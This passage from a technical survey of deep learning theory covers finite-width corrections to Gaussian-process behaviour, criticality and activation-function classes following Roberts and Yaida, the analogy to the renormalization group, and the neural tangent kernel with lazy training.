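These results depend on independent weights. A linear network built from random orthogonal matrices has no fluctuations in signal size. Reusing weights makes deviations from the infinite-width theory build up faster. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) cites a result for linear recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix at every step. In these networks, the deviations build up over a number of steps proportional to √n, where n is the width. At width 10,000, the relevant scale is 100 steps, compared with 10,000 layers for a network with new weights in each layer.

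### The four-point vertex from layer to layer

Linear and ReLU networks without biases are unusually simple because doubling the input doubles every signal. If one layer's random weights happen to make its signals 10 percent too large, the signals in every later layer will also be 10 percent larger than they would have been. In a tanh network, large signals saturate, so the next layer removes part of the excess.

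Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, derived a recursion that accounts for this. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, credits Yaida with the first systematic way to compute finite-width corrections for any depth, width and activation function. Earlier methods covered only particular quantities in linear and ReLU networks.

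For one input and equal widths, the recursion takes only a few steps to derive. The variance of Ĝ in layer ℓ is V^(ℓ)/n, where V is the four-point vertex. The next layer has

Ĝ^(ℓ+1) = C_b + C_W (1/n) Σ_j s(z_j)²

and this varies between draws for two reasons:

- Layer ℓ has only n neurons, so the average of s(z_j)² scatters around its expected value even when Ĝ^(ℓ) is exactly K. This contributes a variance of C_W² (E[s⁴] − E[s²]²)/n.
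- Ĝ^(ℓ) is itself slightly off. If it differs from K by a small amount δ, the next layer's variance changes by χ_∥ δ, where χ_∥ is the parallel susceptibility. This contributes χ_∥² V^(ℓ)/n.

The two contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Multiplying by n gives

V^(ℓ+1) = χ_∥² V^(ℓ) + C_W² ( E[s(z)⁴] − E[s(z)²]² )

with z Gaussian of variance K^(ℓ). The recursion starts from V^(1) = 0, because the first layer is exactly Gaussian, and it neglects terms that are smaller by a further factor of 1/n.

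Yaida used Wick's theorem to obtain the general version, which also covers layers of different widths and several inputs. The theorem replaces the average of a product of Gaussian variables with a sum over all ways of pairing them. With several inputs, V has four input labels and describes, for example, whether draws that make two cat photographs look unusually similar also tend to make two truck photographs look similar.

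For the critical linear and ReLU networks, χ_∥ = 1, and the new term is 2K² for linear networks and 5K² for ReLU networks. V therefore grows by the same amount in each layer, which reproduces the first-order part of the exact formulas.

V/K² can grow much faster with other activation functions. With s(z) = z², each layer multiplies it by 4 and adds 10.7, so it reaches 10.7, 53 and 224 in layers 2, 3 and 4, compared with 5, 10 and 15 in a ReLU network. A small L/n is therefore not enough to keep the fluctuations small for the quadratic function, because they grow exponentially with depth. How V grows at criticality is one of the properties that distinguish the universality classes of Roberts and Yaida.

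The fluctuations also shift the average kernel by an amount proportional to 1/n, which Yaida calls the self-energy correction. In a tanh network, a Ĝ that is too large raises the next layer's variance by less than a Ĝ that is too small by the same amount lowers it, so the average ends up below K. For a single input to a ReLU network, the two effects cancel, so there is no shift. With two different inputs, Nica and Ortmann find a shift in ReLU networks too.

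### How far the first correction holds

Antognini (2019), in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*, obtained the factor of 1/n with a different method, similar to the treatment of the Ising chain. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of n contributions, one from each hidden neuron. Antognini adds these in pairs, halving their number, and divides each sum by √2 to restore the original variance. The Gaussian distribution is a fixed point of this step.

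A small deviation from the Gaussian can be written as a combination of Hermite polynomials, one of each degree. Each grouping step multiplies the part of degree k by 2^(1−k/2). When the weights are symmetric around zero, there is no part of degree three, so the leading part has degree four and halves at each step. Going from n contributions to one takes log₂ n steps, which divides this part by n. Antognini's steps group neurons within one layer, whereas Yaida's go from one layer to the next.

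The resulting probability density is the Gaussian multiplied by

1 + (κ/24)(x⁴ − 6x² + 3)

where x is the output in units of its standard deviation and κ is the excess kurtosis. Compared with a Gaussian, outputs are more common within 0.74 standard deviations of zero and beyond 2.33, and less common in between. Antognini sampled 100 million ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons, all with the same input, and found excellent agreement with this shape. In further samples with widths from 8 to 148, the size of the deviation fell as n^−1.07, close to the predicted n^−1. The decline was slightly steeper at the smallest widths, where the neglected terms matter most.

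Yaida tested deeper networks, with two hidden layers of n and 2n neurons and one output, using a single MNIST digit as input. For each n, Yaida compared a million random draws with the theory. The agreement was very good down to about n = 10 for linear networks, n = 30 for ReLU and n = 100 for the quadratic activation.

The recursion helps explain why these widths differ so much. At widths of 10, 30 and 100, the relative variance of the output's kernel is about 0.30, 0.25 and 0.48, so it varies much less than the width does. In these tests, the first correction was adequate until the relative variance reached a few tenths. If the same limit applies to deeper networks, a 50-layer ReLU network needs roughly 1,000 neurons per layer for the correction to be adequate.

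Nica and Ortmann later simulated ReLU networks of width 64 with up to 32 layers and confirmed that the first-order recursion underestimates the relative variance once L/n is no longer small. At this width, the exact formula for one input gives a relative variance of 0.83 after 8 layers and 10.1 after 32, while the recursion gives 0.63 and 2.5.

The first-order recursion can also miss a dependence between neurons altogether. For a linear network with two orthogonal inputs, it gives zero covariance between one neuron's squared response to the first input and another neuron's squared response to the second. The exact covariance is positive, and Nica and Ortmann saw it clearly after eight layers in networks of width 32.

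### A first influence of the labels

The variation between draws also affects predictions. Different draws have different kernels, and Bayesian inference gives more weight to the draws that fit the training labels better. The labels can therefore influence which kernels get the most weight, unlike at infinite width.

Yaida calculated the leading correction to the Gaussian process prediction. The Gaussian process prediction is linear in the training targets, but the correction, which is proportional to 1/n, includes a term that is cubic in them. For deep linear networks, the leading correction to the average prediction vanishes. Yaida also tested the method on MNIST, using one hidden layer with a quadratic activation function. When there were few training examples, test accuracy was highest at a finite width. This is consistent with finite width reducing overfitting, but quadratic activations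 are rare in practice, and Yaida called for much larger tests.

These predictions come from Bayesian inference, but most networks learn by gradient descent. In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hanin and Nica (2019) studied the kernel that determines how a training step on one input changes the output for another. In deep ReLU networks, the kernel's fluctuations between random initializations are also exponential in L/n. Hanin and Nica conjectured that wide, deep networks with a small but nonzero L/n would be stable enough to train and still flexible enough to learn features from the data.

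## The 2021 effective theory: flow across layers and classes of activation function

By 2020, researchers had recursions for the kernel K and the four-point vertex V, but had worked out the consequences at large depth mainly for linear and ReLU networks. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida solve the recursions approximately for many other activation functions. They find that the functions fall into a few classes, and that the statistics change with depth in the same way within each class. The book contains no experiments. Roberts and Yaida say they checked every formula numerically but did not publish the plots, so the published tests of these results come from other work.

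### From one layer's distribution to the next

Roberts and Yaida describe a layer by its action S, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density, up to a constant. For one input and m neurons of the same layer,

S = (g/2) Σ_i z_i² − (v/8) (Σ_i z_i²)² + …

With the quadratic term alone, the neurons would be independent Gaussians of variance 1/g. The quartic term contains products such as z₁²z₂², which link different neurons and make several of them more likely to be large at once than if they were independent. The quartic term's coefficient v is V/(nK⁴) to leading order, so it shrinks as 1/n. Roberts and Yaida leave out the next term, which has six factors of z and is of order 1/n².

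To move up one layer, they average over all the values that layer ℓ could have taken:

p(z^(ℓ+1)) = ∫ p(z^(ℓ+1) | z^(ℓ)) p(z^(ℓ)) dz^(ℓ)

The first factor in the integral is a Gaussian of variance Ĝ. We write Ĝ = K + Δ and expand the Gaussian in powers of Δ. The average of Δ is of order 1/n and slightly shifts the variance. The average of Δ² is V/n to leading order, and it multiplies a fourth-degree polynomial in z, which produces the quartic term. Higher powers of Δ contribute only at order 1/n² or smaller. The logarithm of the result has the same form as the action of layer ℓ, so we can repeat the calculation with new values of g and v.

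Roberts and Yaida treat the quartic term as small because any quantity one actually computes involves only a few neurons. If we first average over all the others, the quartic term for the remaining m neurons is only of order m²/n. The term is not small for a whole layer of n neurons, where it has n² parts, each of order 1/n, and so adds up to order n, like the quadratic term.

As a result, g depends on how many neurons we keep. In the second layer of a critical ReLU network with width 100 and K = 1, 1/g is about 0.93 for one neuron and 0.70 for a group of ten. The variance of each neuron is 1 in both cases because the quartic term contributes the rest. Roberts and Yaida therefore advise expressing results through the variance and V instead of the coefficients in the action.

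The action depends on the neurons only through Σ z_i², or, with several inputs, only through sums such as Σ z_i(x) z_i(x′). Rotating the whole layer leaves these sums unchanged, so every direction in the layer has the same statistics as a single neuron. Therefore, at initialization, no direction is more likely than any other to represent a feature such as whiskers.

### Finding the critical settings

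Criticality requires χ_∥ = 1 and χ_⊥ = 1 at the fixed point. Searching over all pairs of C_W and C_b would be slow, but both susceptibilities are proportional to C_W, so their ratio depends only on K:

χ_⊥/χ_∥ = K E[s′(z)²] / E[z s(z) s′(z)]

One can therefore look for a K at which this ratio is one and then calculate the settings:

C_W = 1/E[s′(z)²] and C_b = K − E[s(z)²]/E[s′(z)²]

The result is usable only if C_b isn't negative, because it is a variance. Roberts and Yaida obtain the following values.

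| Class | Activation function | K at the fixed point | C_b | C_W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | linear | any value | 0 | 1 |
| Scale-invariant | ReLU | any value | 0 | 2 |
| Zero fixed point | tanh, sine | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half-stable | GELU | 3.56 | 0.173 | 1.983 |
| Half-stable | Swish | 14.32 | 0.555 | 1.988 |
| No critical point | sigmoid, softplus | none | none | none |

A scale-invariant function consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, with slope a₊ for positive z and a₋ for negative z. Doubling z doubles s(z), so every K is a fixed point at the critical weight variance, which is 2/(a₊² + a₋²). For a "leaky" ReLU with slope 0.1 on the negative side, this variance is 1.98.

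Functions in the zero-fixed-point class are smooth and pass through zero at z = 0 with a nonzero slope. Their critical setting is C_W = 1/s′(0)² with C_b = 0. They must also bend so that K falls toward zero.

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), fails because it equals one half at z = 0. Its ratio of susceptibilities reaches one only as K goes to zero, and the formula then gives C_b = −4. Subtracting one half turns the sigmoid into ½ tanh(z/2), which has a critical point at C_W = 16. An unshifted sigmoid network can still meet the looser definition of criticality in the 2016 to 2018 papers, χ_⊥ = 1, but according to the same formulas it needs a C_W of about 100 or more.

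The same trick doesn't work for softplus, ln(1 + e^z), a smooth version of the ReLU. Subtracting ln 2 makes it pass through zero, but K then moves away from its fixed point and eventually grows exponentially. Powers s(z) = z^p, such as z² and z³, fail for another reason. Their ratio of susceptibilities is p/(2p − 1) at every K, which gives 2/3 for the square and 3/5 for the cube.

### GELU and Swish

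GELU and Swish are also smooth relatives of the ReLU. Swish multiplies z by the sigmoid of z, and GELU multiplies it by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. Both dip slightly below zero for negative z before flattening out. Roberts and Yaida find two candidate fixed points for each, but the one at K = 0 with C_W = 4 is unstable.

The other, listed in the table, attracts K from one side only, so they call these classes half-stable. In a GELU network, a kernel that starts slightly above 3.56 moves toward it, while one that starts slightly below settles at about 3.2, where small differences change exponentially. In a Swish network, kernels that start below 14.32 move toward it, while those that start above it end up at about 14.5.

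The instability of GELU and Swish looks harmless by Roberts and Yaida's own numbers. A GELU kernel that starts 0.1 away from the fixed point moves by only about a millionth per layer, and a Swish kernel by less than a ten-millionth, so no practical network is deep enough for this to matter. Roberts and Yaida nevertheless conclude that both functions are inferior to the ReLU, and recommend tanh to anyone who wants a smooth function. Many large language models use GELU or relatives of Swish, together with normalization and residual connections, which make the exact initial variances less important.

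### A tanh network at criticality

In a tanh network with C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, the next kernel is E[tanh²(z)]. For small K, expanding tanh in powers of z gives

K^(ℓ+1) = K − 2K² + (17/3)K³ − …

where K on the right-hand side is the kernel of layer ℓ. If we keep the first two terms and take the reciprocal, 1/K grows by about 2 per layer. After many layers, then,

K ≈ 1/(2ℓ)

At layer 50, K is about 0.01 and a typical preactivation is about 0.1. The next fifty layers only halve K, whereas with C_W = 0.9 it would shrink exponentially.

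The size of the input hardly affects this result. If the kernels for a photograph and a brighter copy start at 0.05 and 0.1, they differ by only about 10 percent fifty layers later. Roberts and Yaida show that the difference in K eventually falls as 1/ℓ², faster than K itself.

Differences in direction last much longer. For two similar inputs of equal size, the squared distance between their preactivations falls as 1/ℓ, just like K, so the angle between them stays almost the same. The expansion gives a similar result for inputs that aren't close together. If both kernels start at 0.1, the correlation between the two inputs' preactivations changes by less than 0.02, however deep the network is. This result is for infinite width, where there is no scatter between draws.

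A critical ReLU network behaves the other way around. It preserves the size of every input exactly, but slowly reduces the angle ψ between them. For small angles,

ψ^(ℓ+1) ≈ ψ − ψ²/(3π)

so the angle eventually falls as 3π/ℓ. Two inputs that start 0.1 radians apart, or about 6 degrees, need about 94 layers to halve the angle, whereas perpendicular inputs need only about six. The susceptibilities miss this effect because the kink in the ReLU adds a correction proportional to the 3/2 power of the squared distance, and an ordinary Taylor series has no such term.

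Tanh seems to give the deep layers of a classifier the better starting point for telling a cat from a truck, because the two photographs differ mainly in direction and only incidentally in overall brightness, and a deep tanh network preserves angles. It does so partly because its signals shrink with depth, which makes each successive layer more nearly linear.

### How the fluctuations grow

The vertex recursion from Yaida's earlier work contains χ_∥² and a new contribution from each layer. For a critical tanh network with small K, χ_∥ is about 1 − 4K and the new contribution is about 2K². Substituting K = 1/(2ℓ) gives

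V^(ℓ+1) ≈ (1 − 4/ℓ) V^(ℓ) + 1/(2ℓ²)

To solve this, try V = c/ℓ. The left-hand side then differs from V^(ℓ) by about −c/ℓ², and the right-hand side by −4c/ℓ² + 1/(2ℓ²). They agree if c = 1/6. Dividing V by nK² = n/(4ℓ²) gives the relative variance of the layer's kernel across the ensemble:

V/(nK²) ≈ (2/3)(ℓ/n) for tanh, compared with about 5(ℓ/n) for ReLU

In a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, the last layer's kernel therefore typically varies by about 18 percent with tanh and about 50 percent with ReLU.

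Each tanh layer adds 2 to V/K², as a linear layer does, because tanh is nearly linear for small signals. But saturation also removes a small part of the V/K² accumulated in earlier layers, and over many layers this reduces the growth to a third of that in a linear network.

The sine function belongs to the same class as tanh. Each layer maps its kernel K to K − K² + …, so K falls as 1/ℓ and is twice as large as for tanh, but V/(nK²) approaches (2/3)(ℓ/n) for both. Roberts and Yaida find that the statistics depend on fewer details of the activation function as depth increases. The scale-invariant class is less uniform, since V/K² grows by 2 per layer for linear networks but by 5 for ReLU.

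Finite width also shifts the average kernel of a tanh network, from 1/(2ℓ) to

½ (1/ℓ − 1/(3n))

Relative to K, this correction grows as ℓ/(3n). Roberts and Yaida show that raising C_W from 1 to 1 + 2/(3n), which is 1.0067 at width 100, stops the growth. The bias variance has to stay at zero even at this level of precision, because a variance of order 1/n would make the correction as large as K at a depth of about √n. They expect further adjustments at order 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, which a network about as deep as it is wide would need in ever finer detail. No choice of C_W removes the scatter between draws.

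### The best depth-to-width ratio

Since the relative variance depends on L/n, Roberts and Yaida use this ratio to distinguish three regimes. When L/n is close to zero, neurons are nearly independent and the infinite-width theory is adequate, however many layers there are. When L/n is small but not negligible, neurons interact and the first correction to that theory describes them well. When L/n is large, the results vary so much between draws that no simple description works.

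To find the boundary between the last two regimes, Roberts and Yaida look for the depth-to-width ratio that maximizes the mutual information between groups of neurons in the same layer, an objective taken from unsupervised learning. Mutual information measures how much observing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, and is zero for independent variables. For a single input, it is zero at infinite width. At finite width it is positive, because all the neurons share the same Ĝ.

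For one input, one can calculate the mutual information from the mixture of Gaussians. Let ε stand for V/(nK²), and let the two groups have m₁ and m₂ neurons. To order 1/n³,

I ≈ m₁m₂ [ ε²/8 − (20 + 3m₁ + 3m₂) ε³/48 ]

This is largest at ε = 4/(20 + 3m₁ + 3m₂). For two single neurons, ε is 0.154, which corresponds to a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.03 for ReLU and 0.23 for tanh. A 50-layer network would need a width of about 1,600 with ReLU but about 220 with tanh. For two groups of five neurons, ε is 0.08 and these widths roughly double, so the "best" ratio depends on how many neurons one compares. Roberts and Yaida find that residual connections raise this ratio.

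This maximum comes from cutting the expansion short. At the maximum, the negative term is two thirds as large as the positive one, so the omitted terms could easily move it. For two single neurons, the formula becomes negative when ε exceeds 0.23, which is impossible for mutual information. In a ReLU network, Hanin and Nica's approximate distribution implies that the true mutual information keeps growing as L/n increases, because the more the shared scale varies between draws, the more can be inferred from the size of one neuron about the size of another.

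It's also unclear why a network should learn best when this quantity is largest. The input is fixed throughout the calculation and only the random weights vary. One neuron's value therefore gives information about another's only by indicating whether this draw of the weights produces large or small signals, which doesn't help the network classify inputs. The ratio is more convincing as an estimate of where the first correction stops being accurate. That estimate is somewhat stricter than Yaida's tests, where the correction still worked at a relative variance of a few tenths.

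The theory's practical advice is less specific. *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks* (2025) applies the theory to networks that predict how strongly atomic nuclei hold together. It recommends a width much larger than the depth, an activation function that has a critical point, and the critical values of C_W and C_b.

### Comparison with the renormalization group

Physicists had linked deep networks to the renormalization group before the 2021 book. In 2014 Mehta and Schwab proposed an exact mapping between a version of Kadanoff's method and stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks that learn the statistics of unlabeled data. Lin and Tegmark disputed the mapping, and Schwab and Mehta replied that they had misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure. That debate concerned a particular kind of network that learns from data, whereas the book's comparison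 concerns random networks and how one calculates their statistics.

In field theory, physicists split a field into a part that varies over short distances and a part that varies over long ones, then average over the short-distance part to get an effective action for the long-distance part. Roberts and Yaida treat the hidden layers like the short-distance part and the output like the long-distance part. They call the change in g and v from layer to layer "representation group flow".

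Physicists call a coupling relevant if it grows along the flow and irrelevant if it shrinks. V/(nK²) grows with depth, so Roberts and Yaida call the interaction between neurons relevant. If it were irrelevant, adding layers would bring a network closer to its infinite-width limit, in which hidden representations don't change during training.

Roberts and Yaida also say that their flow makes concrete a familiar account of image recognition, in which early layers detect edges, middle layers combine them into textures such as fur, and later layers recognize ears and tails. This can't be right in any detailed sense for a fully connected network at initialization, because the first-layer kernel depends on the inputs only through sums of products, Σ x_i x′_i. If we scramble the pixels of every photograph in the same way, these sums stay the same, and so do K and V in every layer. But the scrambled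 photographs contain no recognizable edges or ears, so the flow can't be averaging over fine spatial detail.

Convolutional networks are closer to the physical case because their neurons have positions and because random filters with evenly spread variance blur an image. But the Delta-Orthogonal initialization of Xiao and colleagues removes the blurring, so depth doesn't inevitably cause blurring.

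#### What the average discards

If you remove every second spin from the Ising chain, you can't recover the removed values from the spins that remain, but a neural network layer doesn't have to lose information. In a tanh network whose layers all have the same width, tanh is invertible and a random square weight matrix is invertible with probability one, so in exact arithmetic you can reconstruct each hidden layer from the next. A ReLU layer of the same width usually loses information because it sets about half of its neurons to zero, but a sufficiently wide one can keep everything.

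The calculation discards knowledge of the earlier random weights, so it gives the distribution of preactivations in layer ℓ+1 for someone who knows the input but not which weights were drawn. Anyone with access to the actual network can still follow every detail of the photograph from layer to layer.

Relative entropy makes the distinction clearer. It measures how different a distribution p is from another distribution q, and is defined as the average of ln(p/q) over p. Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson use it to study both deep networks and the renormalization group in *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021). For a neuron in an infinitely wide network that receives one of two inputs with kernels K₁ and K₂, it equals

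½ ( K₁/K₂ − 1 − ln(K₁/K₂) )

For the bright and dark photographs with kernels of 0.1 and 0.05, the relative entropy starts at 0.15. It stays there in a critical ReLU network but falls to about 0.002 after fifty layers in a critical tanh network. If we don't know the tanh network's weights, we can then learn almost nothing from a preactivation about which photograph the network received. If we do know the weights, and the network is finite with layers of equal width, we could still work backward to recover the photograph exactly. So a fall in relative entropy across the ensemble doesn't prove that a particular network has discarded the information.

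A trained classifier may well discard details such as the color of the sofa behind a cat. But which details it should discard depends on the labels, which don't affect the flow at initialization.

#### What plays the part of scale

Each step of the Ising calculation doubles the distance between neighboring spins, so the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the distance. If we compare layers with steps, depth corresponds to the logarithm of a physical length. A quantity that changes exponentially with depth, as most do away from criticality, corresponds to one that changes as a power of length, which is the usual behavior near a physical fixed point. Changes like 1/(2ℓ) correspond to the much slower logarithmic changes that physicists find for "marginal" couplings, which neither grow nor shrink to first order. A network's critical exponents are powers of depth, so they don't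 directly correspond to the exponents that physicists measure in magnets.

A fully connected network has no physical length, and its depth also resembles time. Each layer's distribution depends only on the previous layer's, and Roberts and Yaida describe the step between them as a transition matrix, a term from the theory of random processes. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* discusses a field theory with one time dimension and no space dimensions, which researchers derived directly from the network's equations instead of averaging layer by layer. This approach also gives the finite-width fluctuations, so calculating them doesn't require treating depth as scale.

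Other researchers define the scale differently. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* treats the network's output as a field over the space of possible inputs. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) divides the learning problem into modes and averages over those beyond a cutoff, which is closer to how physicists separate short distances from long ones.

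## How training moves the internal representation, 2018 to 2021

The kernel K and the vertex V describe a network before training. Training changes every weight and bias at every step, but in a very wide network with the usual initialization, it hardly changes the hidden representations. Researchers discovered this in 2018 and spent the next three years calculating how much the representations change at finite width.

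### One gradient step

Suppose a network has a single output f(x), with a target of +1 for cats and −1 for trucks, and takes one training step on a photograph x′ with target y′. For the squared loss ½(f(x′) − y′)², gradient descent changes the parameters by

Δθ = −η (f(x′) − y′) ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x′) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to all the parameters. If the step is small, the output for any other photograph x changes by ∇f(x) · Δθ. Therefore

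Δf(x) = −η Θ(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much a training step on one photograph changes the network's output for another. If Θ is large for two photographs of cats and close to zero for a cat and a truck, a step that raises the output for the first cat also raises it for the second but barely changes it for the truck. With many training examples, the changes from all of them add up.

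Jacot and colleagues rescale the weights so that each starts with variance one, and multiply each weighted sum by 1/√n. This leaves the initial network unchanged, but it makes training steps smaller in wide networks and keeps Θ the same size at every width.

At infinite width, the NTK for a single input follows a simple recursion:

Θ^(ℓ+1) = K^(ℓ+1) + χ_⊥ Θ^(ℓ)

The new layer's own parameters contribute K to Θ, and the parameters of all earlier layers contribute the rest. In a network with 50 layers, constant K and χ_⊥ = 0.9, the first layer contributes about 0.6 percent as much as the last one. In a critical ReLU network without biases, all layers contribute equally, so Θ is the depth times K and the early layers play as large a part in training as the later ones.

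### Why the kernel stays fixed at infinite width

The NTK depends on the weights, so one would expect it to change as they do. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit it has the same value in every random draw and keeps that value throughout training. For a squared loss and very small steps, the errors on the training set then follow

f(t) − y = e^(−Θt) (f(0) − y)

where Θ now stands for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training examples. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of errors across the training set, and the pattern shrinks at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. For 512 MNIST digits and a network of width 10,000, the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern is almost the same for every digit, so the network corrects its average output about forty times faster than anything that distinguishes one digit from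 another.

At the end of training, the average prediction for a new photograph is a weighted sum of kernel values, as in a Gaussian process, but with Θ in place of K. The labels still affect only the coefficients of that sum.

Training changes the kernel of the last hidden layer by only about 1/n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer. Each neuron reaches the output through a weight w_i/√n, so gradient descent moves its preactivation by only about 1/√n, in whichever direction reduces the error. These n small movements all push the output the same way, so together they change it by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows. But the kernel is an average over neurons, and about as many preactivations grow in size as shrink, so their effects on the kernel mostly cancel.

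Jacot and colleagues called this behavior counterintuitive, since people usually assume that training gives the hidden layers good representations. In a layer of 10,000 neurons with activations around one, the activation vector has a length of about 100 and moves by a distance of about one. The movement is uneven across directions, and along the direction of the output weights it is as large as the initial signal, so training the earlier layers still affects the output.

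They also tracked the NTK during training in four-layer ReLU networks. After 200 steps it had grown visibly at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000. Narrower networks seemed to learn faster, perhaps because a larger NTK has the same effect as a larger learning rate. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, because it requires a smooth activation function. It also sends the widths to infinity one layer after another, and assumes the total error over training stays bounded.

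### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that, even without great width, almost any model with adjustable parameters keeps its representation fixed during training if its output is scaled up enough. They called this lazy training. In the opposite case, often called rich training, the representation changes substantially.

Their criterion compares two distances. To remove an error of size |f − y|, the parameters have to move about |f − y|/‖∇f‖. If ‖∇²f‖ stands for the largest curvature of the output as a function of the parameters, then the gradient changes along the way by a fraction of about

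κ = |f − y| ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

When κ is much smaller than one, the model fits its targets before its gradient changes noticeably. It therefore behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point, and the NTK stays constant.

If the network's output starts at zero, multiplying it by a large number α leaves the initial error unchanged but multiplies the curvature by α and the squared gradient by α², so κ falls as 1/α. With α = 1,000, the parameters only have to move a thousandth as far, and any smooth function is nearly linear over such a short distance. Wide networks are lazy under the NTK scaling for a similar reason. If the output of a one-hidden-layer network is divided by its width n instead of √n, the neurons keep moving even at infinite width.

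Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training hurts performance. In one experiment, they trained a larger ReLU network on targets generated by a "teacher" network with three neurons. When the larger network started with small weights, its neurons lined up with the teacher's. With large initial weights, its neurons barely moved, and it did worse on new data even though it fitted the training data almost as well.

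They also trained wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, both normally and with the output scaled up ten million times:

| Network | Normal training, test accuracy | Lazy training, test accuracy | Lazy training, training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep networks. But the lazy networks didn't fit even their training data, because some error patterns shrink extremely slowly under a fixed kernel, so part of the gap of about 30 points comes from unfinished optimization. Other methods with fixed features reached 82 to 84 percent. In *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, Huang and Yau (2019) cite a gap of only 5 to 6 points between convolutional networks and their infinite-width NTKs. The benefit of a moving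 representation on this dataset is probably closer to 5 or 6 points than to 30.

### A two-layer network worked by hand

A linear network with one hidden layer and a single input equal to 1 is simple enough to solve completely. Its hidden activations are the weights w_i, and its output is

f = (1/√n) Σ_i a_i w_i

The derivatives of f are w_i/√n and a_i/√n, so the NTK is

Θ = (1/n) Σ_i (a_i² + w_i²)

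which is close to 2 if all the weights start with variance one. Under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, a squared loss with target y gives

df/dt = −Θ (f − y) and dΘ/dt = −(4f/n) (f − y)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives Θ dΘ = (4/n) f df. Therefore

Θ² − 4f²/n

stays constant throughout training. Let n = 100, and let f move from 0 to 1 with an initial Θ of 2. At the end Θ² = 4.04, so Θ is 2.01 and has risen by about 0.5 percent.

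Each hidden activation w_i changes by about 0.05a_i, typically 5 percent. The mean square of the hidden layer rises by only 0.5 percent, because the first-order changes cancel. With 10,000 neurons, the activations would typically change by 0.5 percent and the mean square by 0.005 percent. The curvature here is 1/√n, so κ is 0.05 at n = 100, the same as the typical relative change in an activation.

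Training changes a network more when the target output is larger. If the target is 10 instead of 1, Θ² grows from 4 to 8 during training, so the NTK rises by 41 percent and training at this width is no longer lazy.

The NTK can also shrink. It falls by 0.5 percent if f moves from −1 to 0, since only the size of the output matters. Over random draws, f starts with a variance of one, and the average change in Θ is

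(y² − 1)/n

For a target of 1, the average change in the NTK across the ensemble is zero, although the NTK of nearly every individual network changes. An ensemble average can therefore hide changes in individual networks.

### A hierarchy of equations

In a nonlinear network, the rate of change of Θ is no longer a simple function of f and Θ. In 2019, two groups dealt with this by introducing a kernel for the rate of change, then another for the rate of change of that kernel, and so on. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, define O₁ = f, O₂ = Θ and

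O_{s+1}(x₁, …, x_{s+1}) = ∇O_s(x₁, …, x_s) · ∇f(x_{s+1})

Any quantity that depends on the weights changes at a rate equal to its gradient times the velocity of the weights, so under gradient flow

dO_s/dt = −Σ_i O_{s+1}(…, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i)

where the sum runs over the training examples. Huang and Yau derived the same infinite chain of equations and named it the neural tangent hierarchy.

The chain becomes useful because its higher members are small. O₃ and O₄ are of order 1/n, and O₅ and O₆ of order 1/n². Anyone who is content with an accuracy of 1/n can treat O₄ as constant and stop there. Dyer and Gur-Ari then obtain the change in the NTK between any two photographs:

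ΔΘ(x₁, x₂) = −Σ_i A_i O₃(x₁, x₂, x_i) + Σ_ij B_ij O₄(x₁, x₂, x_i, x_j)

A_i is the infinite-width error on training example i, summed over time, and B_ij is the corresponding sum for products of two errors. In the two-layer network, O₃ = 4f/n and O₄ = 4Θ/n. If training starts from f = 0 with n = 100, O₃ is zero, O₄ is 0.08 and B is 1/8, so the NTK rises by 0.01, which matches the exact result.

This formula takes the training photographs, their labels and the randomly drawn initial weights, and predicts, to order 1/n, whether training makes the NTK between two particular photographs larger or smaller. A companion formula, which also depends on the labels, gives the resulting change in the output. Neither formula identifies what the two photographs have in common, so a larger NTK between two cat photographs could come from whiskers or from similar sofas.

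Dyer and Gur-Ari found the powers of n with Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to track terms in Gaussian averages. They group the derivatives in an average into clusters, and the number of clusters gives the power of n. They proved this rule for linear networks, for ReLU networks with all inputs equal and for smooth networks with one hidden layer, but it remains a conjecture in general. They also measured the average that controls the first change in the NTK, in networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. This average fell as n^−0.98 for linear networks, n^−1.03 for ReLU and n^−1.01 for tanh.

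Huang and Yau gave a proof for deep networks with smooth activation functions and fixed depth, up to logarithmic factors. Their bound improves on the earlier 1/√n bounds. They also proved that cutting off the chain at a higher level gives better accuracy, but only for a limited training time, which grows roughly as the square root of the width. To guarantee that the network fits P training examples within that time, they need a width of at least about P³. For 45,000 photographs, this is about 90 trillion neurons per layer. Real networks train successfully at far smaller widths, so the theorem does not establish how well the equations describe them late in training.

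### How depth changes the estimate

All these results hold the depth fixed while the width grows. If the depth grows too, the NTK has the exponential fluctuations that Hanin and Nica found in ReLU networks. For one input,

E[Θ²] / E[Θ]² is of order exp(5L/n)

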